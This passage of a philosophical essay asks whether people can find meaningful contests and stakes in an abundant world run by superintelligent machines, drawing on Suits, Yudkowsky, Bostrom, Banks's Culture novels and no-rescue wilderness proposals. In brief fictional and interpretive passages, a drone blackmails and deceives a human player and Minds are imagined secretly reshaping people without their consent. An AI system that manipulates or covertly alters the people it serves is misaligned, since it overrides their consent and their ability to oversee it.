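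The program couldn't benefit from the game. Nguyen suggests that the most magnificent purpose of games may be to turn one person's hostile impulses into satisfaction for somebody else, which requires another person. Hemmingsen (2020) rejects both Simon's account and Nguyen's, but makes the need for another person even more basic. He argues that the most fundamental value in sport is that it converts a personal enemy (*inimicus*) into a public one (*hostis*). A program is nobody's personal enemy, and in Suits's utopia, where psychology has removed people's quarrels, there might be no personal enemies to convert.

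Real opponents can also get hurt. Nguyen imagines a skilled martial artist who seeks out cocky beginners, gets them to agree to a fight and humiliates them. Nguyen thinks this is nasty despite their consent. Someone who enjoys crushing beginners would do less harm by playing against a program, so an overseer would have a good reason to offer him one.

Nguyen's view of stakes is closer to the comfortable overseer's than it may appear. A player who can put aside her wish to win when the game ends suffers little lasting loss. Only people who care about having won have real stakes, and for them, Nguyen says, the game is zero-sum. He illustrates the difference with twins. Thi values being skilled, while Iht values the experience of improving and struggling. A scientist offers them a safe drug that will erase each month's progress at badminton. Thi refuses, but Iht should accept, because he can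 then enjoy the steep early part of learning repeatedly. An overseer could keep Iht happy for centuries without letting him make any lasting progress.

Nguyen's later book, *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), puts more weight on aesthetic experience, such as a player's sense of the elegance of her own decisions. Hurka (2022) agrees that striving play provides such experiences and that they have worth, but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. For a player who cares about the beauty of her own moves, a human opponent matters if he leads her to make more beautiful moves, or if knowing that he is human changes the experience, and an experiment could test for either effect.

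### When nothing outside the game depends on it

The utopians' wish to feel useful suggests an objection that better opponents won't resolve, which is that the result of a game changes nothing outside it if food, health and shelter are secure whatever happens. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about games without lasting consequences. Hurka agrees that something is missing. He compares winning a high-level chess tournament with equally difficult political work that frees a nation from oppression, and says we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. Utopians could go through every step of farming or medicine, but if pressing a button would have produced the food or the cure, they haven't fed or cured anyone who would otherwise have gone without.

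Hurka doesn't think this is a reason to keep famine. He recalls Moore's point that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, even though such compassion is better than compassion for imaginary pain. A world without a real good can still be better overall because it also lacks the evil that the good requires.

Suits has a more direct answer to the complaint that utopian games serve no further purpose. He argues that if everything were a means to something else, nothing would be worth having. Games are what remains when all the useful work is finished, so they are what the work was for. He also doesn't expect people to fill eternity with the games they play now. The Grasshopper wants them to start inventing games that would take as much energy to master as people now spend coping with scarcity, in case utopia arrives before they have anything to do in it.

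This answers the claim that an activity must be useful to be worthwhile, but it doesn't satisfy the people in the Grasshopper's vision, who know the argument and still want to be needed. Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose is one later attempt to help them. Some people seem able to accept futility. In *A Vision of Paradise Lost*, a coach recalls calling timeouts to break the other team's momentum. After reading all of *The Grasshopper*, he came to think players should recognise sport's "splendid futility", and he began to interfere much less with either team. However, results had counted during his career, so his case is weak evidence of how he would feel if they never had.

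Suits returned to the subject in *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel that appeared in full only after his death. According to its publisher, the book works out the implications of his utopia in depth and explains how games can ease the fear of death. That is a comfort for people who still have something to lose, but it also gives games a use, which is awkward if they are supposed to be valuable apart from any use.

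The objection is weaker against contests than against carpentry, because a loss can last without affecting anyone's food supply. Kretchmar has argued that much of the drama of sport comes from a loser's chance to redeem himself next time, and that athletes want to have won, not merely to have tried. Nguyen replies that a player in an amateur football league can care about winning for many seasons and still play for the sake of the struggle. On either view, this year's win can make up for last year's defeat only if that defeat still stands. Suits's machines could let it stand, so two utopians with everything they need could still have something to lose to each other.

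## Banks's Culture and Yudkowsky's objection to it

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a world almost as free of need as Suits's utopia and put superintelligent machines in charge of it. His nine novels and one story collection about the Culture describe thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy, with no money and no need to work. They live for about four centuries, can switch off pain, and recover from wounds that would kill or maim anyone else. Machines called Minds run the starships and most of the artificial worlds. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes the status of humans aboard those ships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Citizens can vote on any issue, though machines usually carry out the decisions.

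Banks expected that people who only enjoyed themselves would find life slightly empty. Contact, the branch of the Culture that studies other civilisations and sometimes interferes in them, does good works that let everyone else feel useful at second hand. People who crave power are harder to satisfy, and most end up playing elaborate games, some in virtual realities so absorbing that a player can forget there is anything else. Anyone who refuses that too can leave and try to rise in a rougher civilisation. She loses the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises her arrival so that she doesn't start too far ahead of the locals. Her rivals and losses there would be real, but Contact has limited her starting advantage and may interfere again later.

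### A champion with nothing to win

Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is the Culture's most famous board-game player, and winning bores him. According to Fantasy-Faction's *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks*, he wonders whether games can mean anything when people lack nothing and so have nothing to win. *The State at Play* (Horová, 2022) quotes the critic Simone Caroti, who blames the lack of tangible risk, without which both living and gaming lose their flavour.

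The plot complicates that diagnosis, because the Culture's games do have real stakes, at least for somebody with a famous name. As Horová tells it, Gurgeh's boredom lifts while he is still at home, when a young woman challenges him to a public match and nearly beats him. He accepts secret help from a drone, a small intelligent machine, to try for a perfect win that nobody has ever managed. The attempt fails, and the drone threatens to expose him unless he takes on a mission for Contact. The blackmail works because his reputation matters to him and the Culture's wealth can't replace it.

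The mission takes him on a two-year voyage to the Empire of Azad, where a game also called Azad decides who gets power. Roughly every six years, about 12,000 players enter its main tournament, and the winner becomes emperor. Players who drop out early can still compete for lesser careers. In theory anyone can rise this way, but Horová points out that the elite keeps good schooling and training to itself. Gualeni (2021), in *Fictional Games and Utopia*, observes that the Culture has removed discomfort and uncertainty from life except in games and sports. In the Empire, people's whole lives are uncertain, and the game decides what happens to them.

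Gurgeh's opponents there want to win. Several secretly agree to gang up on him, which the rules allow, and one match carries a bet that the loser will be castrated. The emperor, facing defeat in the final, has his men set fire to the castle and tries to kill Gurgeh. Yet Gurgeh risks less than the people he plays. A Culture body should recover from castration, and another drone, Flere-Imsaho, travels with him. The drone deflects the emperor's shot at Gurgeh, which kills the emperor, and refuses to tell Gurgeh whether this was intentional.

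Flere-Imsaho tells Gurgeh that the Culture sent him to bring the empire down. If a foreigner with two years' practice could beat people who had studied the game all their lives, the game was a poor way of choosing rulers. On the last page the reader learns that Flere-Imsaho, in disguise, had also been the blackmailer. Kara.Reviews' review of *The Player of Games* describes Contact as manipulating Gurgeh in a far deeper game than the one he thinks he is playing.

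The Culture therefore arranged Gurgeh's reason for going, his training on the voyage, his protection and the political use of his success. It didn't create his opponents, and nothing in the plot shows it choosing his moves. Whether this makes Azad an engineered contest depends on what the Minds wanted. If they wanted to topple an empire, they used a real contest for their own purpose. One reader of the novels thinks they mainly wanted to give Gurgeh some perspective, with the empire's fall as a welcome side effect. In that case they chose his opponents and the difficulty for the effect on him, and the contest was engineered. Gurgeh never learns the whole truth, so he can't tell which kind of contest he won.

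### The extra lion

Yudkowsky admires *The Player of Games* but wouldn't want the Culture to be humanity's future. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he concedes that the Culture has very complicated games, but complains that they are "not things with enduring consequences, woven into the story of your life". He also notes that people who want something ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work out how to get it themselves. They have little reason to become stronger, and they seem no cleverer at four hundred than they were when young.

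Yudkowsky's main complaint is about the Minds themselves, which he compares to Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help Aslan overthrow a witch, but he gathered the army before they arrived and defeats her himself, so the children are hardly needed. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without the lion.

Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that the problem is the Minds' meddling, which better laws could forbid. Gurgeh's treatment makes that reply tempting, but a Mind that never lied to anyone would still outdo people at everything they attempted. Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer a world with the same health, wealth, freedom and technology but no Minds. Pleasure alone couldn't explain such a preference, just as it couldn't explain a refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine.

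Yudkowsky also doesn't think Contact's good works can supply the meaning that life in the Culture lacks. Rescuing people is a job to finish as fast as possible, and eventually nobody will be left to rescue. The Minds could also do it faster. If they hand out jobs that any Mind could do better and almost instantly, just to give people something meaningful to do, then people aren't really needed, and he thinks they need to be.

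Gurgeh's mission is a partial exception, because a stronger machine isn't necessarily a better substitute in a contest meant to show what people can do. The Minds had the weapons to crush Azad themselves, but they needed a human player to discredit its game. If a superintelligence had won, the Azadians would have learned little about whether their best people deserved to rule.

As a remedy, Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligences off the playing field where human-level people live or changing those people's emotions so that they don't mind being overshadowed. He wants people to grow into Minds themselves, at a rate that is good for them, and to decide along the way what other minds to create. He would make the first superintelligence something that isn't a person, because creating a new kind of person can't be undone. He also thinks people should accept some kinds of help. In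 an earlier essay on challenge, he wrote that if an alien superintelligence offered a cure for cancer for thirty dollars, people should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of finding a cure.

One reader pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, as the first remedy allows, whoever grows fastest will overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested separating people who grow too fast from everyone else, or slowing their experience of time so that their abilities grow at the same pace as other people's. He called both "singleton solutions", so keeping superintelligences out of human contests may itself require an overseer that doesn't compete but decides who can.

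### Why a race needs other runners

Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't depend on whether people have human opponents. Suppose a hundred people with no rivals are working out the laws of physics together on a planet that no Mind ever visits. The complaint doesn't apply to them, because their work is hard and nobody else will do it for them. But it applies in full to Gurgeh at home, even though he has a gifted young opponent who badly wants to beat him, because a Mind could beat them both.

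In the essay on challenge, Yudkowsky argues that in a race it matters that the other runners are real and that you have a real chance of winning or losing. He means that no outside intelligence should have chosen you to win, not that the outcome must escape the laws of physics. He compares this with love, where someone can care whether her partner is a human being or a convincing chatbot that feels nothing, even if she will never find out. By this standard, an overseer who picks the winner spoils a race even when all the runners are people.

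This comes much closer to defending real rivals, but it mostly describes what Yudkowsky values. Someone who runs because they enjoy it could agree with him about love and still not care who is in the next lane. His standard also doesn't require people to compete with their own bodies. No runner designed her own leg muscles, he says, so a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. Readers objected that the designers hadn't designed their own brains either, and he replied that he had only said "purer". The designers would still have something to lose in such a race, even though the cars would not.

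In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky asks whether a good life needs losses. Guides to writing fiction tell authors to hurt their characters, and stories in which everything goes right are painful to read. This suggests that a world without pain would contain no stories worth reading, and so nobody would want to live in it. Yudkowsky doubts that people need their world to be worth reading about, since most go years without facing a danger like an assassin and don't feel their lives are emptier for it. Perhaps striving is enough for a story or a life, even without pain.

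Yudkowsky cites experiments in which losing $50 hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining $50 pleases. If two equally matched players each put up $50, the winner gains 50 units of satisfaction and the loser loses 100 to 125. Together they end up 50 to 75 units worse off, before counting any fun they had playing. An overseer whose goal was to keep people comfortable would stop the bet unless the fun made up the difference.

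Yudkowsky leans towards what he calls the path of courage, which removes the kinds of pain that destroy people and keeps the rest. There could be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". This rule would allow Ding's defeat in Singapore but probably not Azad's castration bet. A loss could last without ruining the loser, so real stakes wouldn't have to include everything people now risk in war or poverty. But Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have shown that this is better than a world without pain. He admits that he hasn't lived both ways and that the path of courage may appeal to him only because it is the smaller change.

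### More champions, fewer rivals

Even without Minds, most people have somebody better than them at everything they do. Yudkowsky's *Dunbar's Function* (2008) suggests that the size of the world is part of the problem. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared brain and group sizes in 36 primate genera and found that the relative size of the neocortex explained 76% of the variation in group size. Extended to humans, the trend predicted groups of 148, usually rounded to 150, with a confidence interval of 100 to 230. Yudkowsky calls a literal reading of the number more or less bogus. Hunter-gatherer bands typically have 30 to 50 members, and player groups in the online game *World of Warcraft* are most cohesive at about 50.

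Yudkowsky writes that in a small community it would be easier to find something important at which to be the best. The argument doesn't depend on the community's exact size. If there are 50 fields with one champion each, and nobody holds two titles, a single community of 8 billion people has 50 champions, or one person in 160 million. If the same people are divided into communities of 150, there are about 53 million communities and about 2.7 billion champions, a third of everyone alive.

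The titles would mean less, however. If talent is spread evenly, an average local champion is worse than about 53 million people elsewhere. Local contests would also be small. If everyone competes seriously in just one of the 50 fields, each champion has beaten only two people, and with 150 fields, everyone is a champion without an opponent. First place is a positional good, so dividing people up creates more first places only by making each contest smaller.

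Inventing more fields doesn't help much either. Yudkowsky calls a specialisation natural if it would arise without an oversupply of people looking for something to excel at. Being the best at Go counts if many people know the game and play it, while being the best at tennis played with a football is easier and, he says, a tad artificial. He thinks the modern world has far more than 50 natural specialisations but far fewer than one per person.

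People may also not want an overseer to split humanity into small groups to create more winners. One reader pointed out that migrants keep moving to places where their neighbours are richer than they are. Another replied that some migrants to Canada had been despondent for a while because their social position fell as their income rose. Both could be right if people care about rank, but less than they care about money and opportunity. In that case, many people would leave the small groups and the contests arranged for them.

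If a Mind joined every community and competed, it would win all 50 titles in each, and the number of human champions would fall from 2.7 billion to none. If people left the Minds out of the rankings, the number would stay at 2.7 billion.

### Readers who would keep the Minds

Several readers of *Amputation of Destiny* thought it was enough to leave the Minds out of the rankings. One recalled a scene from Banks's later novel *Look to Windward*, in which a celebrated composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from what he has done, and they go on to discuss climbing a mountain that a helicopter could reach. Another reader added that people still hold chess tournaments. These examples answer Yudkowsky's complaint for games and perhaps for art, but his point about being needed still stands, as does Hurka's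 about farming and medicine in utopia.

A different reader tried to answer that point with the principle of comparative advantage. A country that is worse at producing everything can still be worth trading with, so Minds might still have a use for human labour. Another reader replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If humans exist anyway, the human should make a widget, and together they can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the matter that sustains the human could support a second Mind instead, the two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. So the Minds have a reason to employ humans who already exist, but no reason to keep sustaining them. Even then, being needed for one extra widget is unlikely to satisfy the wish Yudkowsky describes.

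Some readers said they would welcome stronger minds. One liked the diversity they would bring, and said he had no reason to care who the main character in the story of intelligent life was, because it would never be him. Almost nobody in a world of 8 billion stands out now, which supports his point. Yudkowsky could answer that he means humanity as a whole, and that people can take pride in what humanity does without doing it themselves, as supporters do with a team. Some people would feel the loss of humanity's central role keenly, and others wouldn't notice it.

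Someone else asked to be sent to the Culture, and said that anyone who found life meaningless merely because that option existed should modify themselves and leave him alone. His request brings Yudkowsky's two remedies into conflict. Keeping the Minds away restricts everybody, including people who like having them around, whereas a change of emotions can be left to those who want it. But a woman who wants to be the best might reasonably refuse that change, because it would remove her desire without satisfying it.

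Another reply is that people need the Minds to stop would-be conquerors. That would require the Minds only to stay within reach. A powerful AI could commit to staying out of human affairs except to stop other AIs or an army, and leave writing symphonies and doing physics to people.

One critic complained that Yudkowsky was stating his intuitions, which differed from most people's, without arguing for them. Yudkowsky asked what else an argument about final values could be, beyond describing a situation vividly enough for readers to discover what they prefer. That is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the readers' disagreement important evidence, and many of them didn't share his preference. They were also a small group interested in superintelligence, so their reactions are a poor guide to how common either preference is.

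In 2025 another reader deliberately interpreted the novels against Banks's apparent intentions and found a dystopia. Almost none of the Culture's thirty trillion people are violent, fanatical or even very competitive. People like Gurgeh are rare there but common on Earth. He concludes that the Minds must control what people are like, probably by changing their genes. He also thinks the use of human agents on Contact's secret missions is a sham, since the Minds could build artificial agents that did the work better. If he is right about the missions, Gurgeh's trip to Azad gave him the kind of made-up role that Yudkowsky said would fail to supply meaning, although Gurgeh may have found it meaningful because he didn't know it was made up.

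The evidence for hidden control is thin. The interpretation rules out from the start the most likely explanation for the placid population, which is that it suited the stories Banks wanted to tell. Banks also says openly that the Culture has megalomaniacs and diverts them into games. But if the Minds did breed people who don't mind being overshadowed, they applied Yudkowsky's second remedy to thirty trillion people without asking them. Those people would be content, and they would truthfully tell any overseer who asked that they didn't miss having something important to compete for.

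## Bostrom's solved world and places where no rescue comes

Banks's Minds could outdo people at almost everything, but they sent Gurgeh to Azad because they had a use for a human player. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom instead supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well, until no practical purpose requires human effort. He calls this condition *post-instrumental* and a world that has reached it a *solved world*. Human nature has also become malleable, so people can change what they want and enjoy.

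Bostrom considers the loss of jobs the smaller part of the problem. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, and "deep redundancy", in which people's efforts on their own behalf also become pointless. People without jobs can still exercise to get fit and study to learn. In a solved world, tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit the knowledge into their brains. Interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton because they give a life its shape. He asked whether people without such needs would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

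### Two yachts and an inch of ground

Abundance might end most competition over resources, as Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom's predictions on life in an AI utopia* notes, but it can't let more than one person be first. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. One has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and the first then adds 20 metres to his. However rich the world becomes, one of them will be disappointed. They remain real rivals even though neither has to do anything except place an order, because AIs can design and build the yachts.

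Contests like this could take up more of people's attention as they get richer. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that as wealth increases, positional goods make up a growing share of what people want, so people spend more time competing. Bostrom offers a similar explanation for why people never got the short working week that John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago. They work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the remaining gain on consumption, much of it meant to outdo the neighbours. The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about the losers. In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, he says that anyone who missed out on a fashionable scarce object would still have a planet-sized palace and eternal bliss.

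According to The Economist, Bostrom thinks some competition is a failure of coordination, while some, such as sport, has intrinsic value and is worth preserving. If both billionaires add 20 metres, their ranks stay the same and each has paid for 20 metres he didn't otherwise want. Both would gain from an agreement to stop that bound them both. Two tennis players who agreed to stop trying to beat each other would also keep their ranks, but they would lose the match they came to play. Chess remained popular after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, so people evidently don't give up such contests just because a machine would win them.

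The kind of contest doesn't always show whether the competitors want it to end. Tennis players might gladly accept a limit on training hours and still want to play every match. A billionaire might enjoy building a bigger yacht than his rival more than he enjoys sailing. An overseer would have to ask the competitors whether they would want to stop if everyone else did. Each billionaire would refuse to stop alone, even if both were tired of the contest.

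The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underplays how much competition would remain. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that evolution requires only inherited traits that affect how fast their bearers reproduce. The first AI that can copy itself and pass on a stable design will found a lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially, and different lineages will compete. Even if they captured 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light, the supply would be finite, so anyone who wanted even a little territory would have to fight another superintelligence for it.

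Nobody would need to arrange these contests, and the losses could be permanent. But the serious competitors would be superintelligences, so Schwitzgebel's argument better explains how they would avoid boredom than how people would find rivals they could beat. The argument also works only if nobody can stop the copying. He guesses that a future without such competition would be unstable because a single fast-reproducing lineage would start it again, but a singleton could prevent that lineage from appearing.

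### Sad unless you climb Everest

Bostrom's remedy for a lack of things people need to do is *artificial purpose*, a goal people create to give someone something to strive for. His example is golf, which also fits Suits's definition of a game. A person in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that rule out asking an AI for the result.

Bostrom grants that some people will find such goals fake, since nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. He looks for cases where one person's wishes give another person something that really needs doing. Alexander's version uses Everest. Suppose Ada pledges to be sad unless Ben climbs it. Ben cares about Ada, so he has a reason to climb that he didn't invent. He can't ask an AI to carry him up, because Ada would stay sad. If she can't keep the pledge unaided, technology can make her sad. Ada benefits too, because she has made a difference by giving Ben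 a task that only he can do.

Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and Bostrom calls his own version "a bit hokey". Ben climbs to relieve a sadness that Ada took on only to give him a reason to climb. An overseer that aims to keep people comfortable would cheer her up at once, and Ben would no longer need to climb. If the overseer respects the pledge, Ben has to choose between making a dangerous climb and leaving his friend unhappy, and he may not want that choice.

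The pledge also gives Ben no rival, since he and Ada want the same thing, but a second pair could provide one. Suppose Carl pledges to be sad unless Dora reaches the summit first, and Ada makes the same pledge about Ben. Ada or Carl will then be sad whatever happens, and each climber can make their own friend happy only by disappointing the other climber's friend. Alexander gives the World Cup as a more natural version of the scheme. Football supporters do roughly the same thing without a formal pledge, and when 48 teams enter, the supporters of 47 don't get the result they wanted.

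Bostrom thinks traditions could create purposes in a subtler way. If people want to continue a ritual their ancestors performed, they have to perform it themselves rather than send robots. Likewise, two villages can keep up a yearly match only if the villagers play each other. Their rivalry would have developed over generations, so it would be less contrived than Ada's pledge, although the villagers would still be choosing to continue it.

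Some people will still ask what the point is if nobody needs their efforts. Bostrom answers more broadly that pleasure, beauty and absorbing tasks might compensate for any loss of meaning, and that life might have meaning anyway. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which people can't do if their efforts are redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good wouldn't be enough, and develops a theory of meaning in which it can be enough.

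Hammerton objects that Bostrom leaves both halves of this answer unfinished. Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh different goods against each other, which he would need to do to show that rich experiences make up for lost meaning. He also doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its competitors. An overseer choosing between a real final and two faked victories would also need a way to weigh different goods.

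In another *Book review*, Peter McCluskey thinks Bostrom worries too much about purpose. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to it, and McCluskey expects his own feelings about it would change greatly if he lived for millions of years. If he is right, an overseer that asked people today how much they valued struggle could preserve a preference they would later lose.

### A forecast that is never wrong

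Bostrom counts on sport to supply drama and the possibility of failure, but Alexander doubts that sport could survive perfect knowledge. He says that success in weightlifting comes fairly directly from biology and training, and that the sport stays exciting because nobody fully understands either. If a laboratory could read a person's potential from her genes, and scientists had found the best training programme for every body, a computer could tell her exactly what she would lift after one or two years. Only a few people with extraordinary genes would bother to compete, and one of them would lose the gold medal to another because he missed a training session for his mother's funeral.

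Team sports would be harder to predict. Alexander imagines a computer that gives the Boston Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning a baseball game, because it can't predict some gusts of wind. The game is still a contest, because the other team wins 21.4% of the time and nobody knows in advance when. In a best-of-seven series with the same odds in every game, the weaker team's chance falls to about 4%.

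But if a computer that is never wrong gives one team a 100% chance of winning, the other team can't win, and everyone knows it before the first pitch. By Kretchmar's definition, the favourites don't face a test either, because their success is certain. The problem is that people know the forecast. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the result of a fair race may follow from the laws of physics, and the runners still have to run to find out what it is. An overseer that could predict every game might therefore keep its forecasts secret until after the game, if people trusted it not to tell anyone.

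Rivals can also make a public forecast fail. Suppose the computer announces that a footballer will aim a penalty to the goalkeeper's left. The goalkeeper prepares to dive left, so the footballer aims right. Announcing right would fail in the same way, so the computer can safely publish odds but not a certain prediction. A weightlifter can prove the computer wrong only by lifting less than it predicted. Alexander's objection is therefore strongest for sports in which people take the same test side by side, and weaker where opponents respond to each other.

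Even Bostrom's two weightlifters have a kind of contest. The computer's prediction depends on how each man trains. The one who gave up a gold medal to bury his mother had a real rival and suffered a real loss. But the two men were competing over who would sacrifice more for the sport, which few people would pay to watch.

Alexander also thinks perfect knowledge would make fairness hard to define. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best one. If parents could choose their children's genes, a champion's victory might belong partly to her parents. Keeping sport fair might require a surveillance state, and much of the skill would go into arguing about the rules. Alexander instead imagines a place where nobody really understands genetics or training, everyone has a randomly selected biological body, and "all you can do is lift and hope".

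### Zones without rescue

A place where no rescue comes would be one kind of "utopia-free zone". Alexander found the idea in a few passing references in *Deep Utopia*, which he says were the only sentences he appreciated without reservation. In the simplest version, the zone has no wish-granting robots. Someone who falls into a crevasse on Everest can't have them carry her home to bed, and if she dies there, she stays dead.

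Americans debated something similar in the 1980s. Adirondack Explorer describes an essay by the physicist and mountaineer Robert Kruszyna, who argued that guaranteed rescue took away climbing's adventure, "probably the only meaningful justification for an otherwise useless activity". He and his wife went into the mountains without telling anyone where they were going. Others called for "no-rescue wilderness" on federal land. Coon, in *Hike at Your Own Risk* (2020), argues that a ban on government rescues in selected areas would deter inexperienced hikers and spare search teams costs and danger. The concerns about search teams wouldn't apply in a solved world where an overseer could send robots, but Kruszyna's objection to guaranteed rescue still would.

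Nobody seems to have put these proposals into practice. *What ever happened to the proposals for no-rescue zones for backpackers?*, a forum discussion that lists suggestions from 1983 onwards, found no evidence that any agency had adopted one. Contributors pointed out that people could wander in by mistake, and that if police still answered reports of assault, an injured hiker could claim to have been assaulted. A passage quoted from 1995 gives the more basic reason that climbers in trouble call for help, and if they don't, their families call politicians.

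The National Park Service offers some rescue on Denali in Alaska but doesn't guarantee it. Its *Troubling Trends* warns climbers not to rely on rangers, who respond only to immediate threats to life, limb or eyesight and sometimes can't come at all. *Rangers respond to two search and rescue cases overnight* (2026) reports that four climbers fell near Denali Pass, at 18,200 feet, in late May 2026. A helicopter that couldn't land lifted one survivor out on a long line. The Park Service then changed its search for the other three to a recovery effort (National Park Service, 2026). Denali stays dangerous despite the rangers because they often can't reach people in time, a limit that a powerful overseer might not have.

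Suppose one climb in fifty ends in an accident that will kill the climber unless somebody rescues her. Without rescue, her risk of death is 2%. If rescue works 99% of the time, the risk falls to 1% of 2%, or 0.02%. In 10,000 climbs, 2 climbers die instead of 200.

She might respond by taking more chances. Martin and Blackwell (2016), in *Influences on Wilderness Visitor Behavior*, surveyed 635 visitors to a Californian wilderness and interviewed 65 people by telephone. Their results suggest that carrying a rescue beacon may lead people to travel alone and off-trail more often. But with a rescue service this good, she can't get back to a 2% risk on any single climb, because only 1% of climbers would die even if every attempt ended in a potentially fatal accident.

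The smaller risk may still involve a large stake, because people in a solved world could have much more life to lose. A climber today who has 40 years left and accepts a 2% risk of death without rescue gives up 0.8 of a year on average. Someone with 5,000 years left would give up 100 years at the same risk. If nearly perfect rescue cut her risk to 0.02%, she would still give up a full year on average, which is more than the climber does if every year counts equally.

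### The climber who changes her mind

Alexander asks what should happen if a climber lies dying in the crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. If the overseer rescues her, later climbers will know it would rescue them too, and the zone will be dangerous only to people who can't call in time. He suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand. That would make a plea unmistakable, but it would also remove most of the stake, because a climber who used it would lose only the summit.

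The overseer could instead let a climber make a binding refusal of rescue, like a Death Jockey's contract in Williams's novel but with no restoration afterwards. It would then let her die when she no longer consented, even though it could save her. A defender of the contract could say that she decided calmly and is now terrified, and that the climb could never have been truly dangerous if she had been free to cancel her refusal.

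But by the time she begs, she has already set out, faced the mountain and believed that nobody would come. Letting her die adds nothing to her adventure, though it benefits later climbers by convincing them that their own danger is real. She may have relied on earlier refusals in the same way, which gives later climbers some claim on her, but keeping the sport exciting for others is a lot to ask of a dying person. The overseer could secretly save her and announce that she had died, but then later climbers would fear a danger that didn't exist, and she could never go home.

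If the robots were kept too far away to arrive in time, at least no machine would stand by and watch, but the overseer would still have chosen that distance knowing that some people would beg for rescue. Rescue could instead be left to volunteers. The 1980s proposal recalled in the forum discussion would have barred government agencies from rescuing people but allowed private rescuers. In a solved world, such volunteers would have a rare chance to help a stranger who actually needed them, and they would have to risk their own lives to reach her. But the climb would become safer as they got better at rescuing people.

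An overseer could also adopt something like Denali's rule and step in only to save life, limb or eyesight. A climber could then lose a record for good or come home with a permanent scar, so the stakes would be real. This resembles Yudkowsky's path of courage, but it wouldn't satisfy Kruszyna, who thought people should accept the full consequences of going into the wilderness.

### Chosen danger and real disputes

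Danger in a zone is real even though the climber could have stayed at home, because death on a voluntary climb is as permanent as death in an earthquake. If having a choice made danger pretend, almost every mountaineer's danger would be pretend today. Nobody has to climb Everest, and Alexander points out that people can already hire a helicopter to the top.

The reason for taking a risk can still matter. A doctor who enters a ward during an epidemic does so for her patients and would be glad if the danger disappeared, while Kruszyna wouldn't have been glad to find her mountain perfectly safe. People who admire courage in a good cause may value the doctor's risk more, even if the climber is more likely to die. A zone can easily provide danger for its own sake, but it can provide the doctor's kind of risk only if somebody inside needs help, as the stranded climber needs her volunteers.

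Whether people can leave may matter more than whether they chose to enter. Alexander wonders if a solved world would have its own Amish, doing heavy farm work and knowing they would go hungry if the corn failed. If a hungry farmer can leave and get dinner, she has a safe word. If she can't, the stakes are real, but the overseer faces the same problem as with the dying climber, and now it also involves children who never agreed to live there.

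Someone who forgot that he had chosen a risk could feel that it was imposed on him. Alexander imagines a simulation in which a person loses his memory of the solved world and is born as Napoleon in Corsica in 1769. He can't call for rescue because he doesn't know that rescue exists. But he wakes up safely after dying, and a designer may have made his life more exciting than the real Napoleon's, perhaps with an invasion of Cancún instead of Russia. His enemies may be programs with nothing to lose. Alexander does suggest that a person's reputation could suffer after he leaves such a simulation, if a public scoreboard showed his friends how morally he had behaved.

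A zone where no rescue comes can restore stakes without restoring opponents, because mountains and failed harvests aren't rivals. Politics could supply opponents. Alexander says Bostrom barely touches on politics, and that people would still have open questions to argue about, such as whether to allow zones with no safe word. Some would campaign to save anyone who begged for rescue, and others for the right to make a binding choice. Both sides would want to win, since the result would determine whether some people lived or died, and knowing more about the dangers wouldn't settle which side was right.

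This would be a real contest only if the overseer accepted the outcome, including one it thought mistaken. If it would overrule a vote to permit the zones, campaigning could not affect the result. Self-governing communities could each set their own rule, but people might still want to save climbers in neighboring ones. An overseer could end the dispute by altering what people wanted, since human nature is malleable in a solved world. It could also keep the dispute going to give people something to fight over, but those campaigning to save climbers would want the question settled, especially while climbers were dying.

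## Experiments with human and computer opponents

People in a future run by AI could still find danger on a mountain, but to have a rival they would need a person who wanted to beat them, or at least something they believed was a person. For about twenty years, psychologists have tested how much that belief matters, usually by having people play against what they think is a person or a computer and measuring their enjoyment. In *Game AI Not Fun?*, Ito (2026) reviewed 20 of these studies with support from Sony Interactive Entertainment and pooled 25 results from nine of them. On average, people responded better to human opponents, with an effect size of 0.63 (Hedges' *g*).

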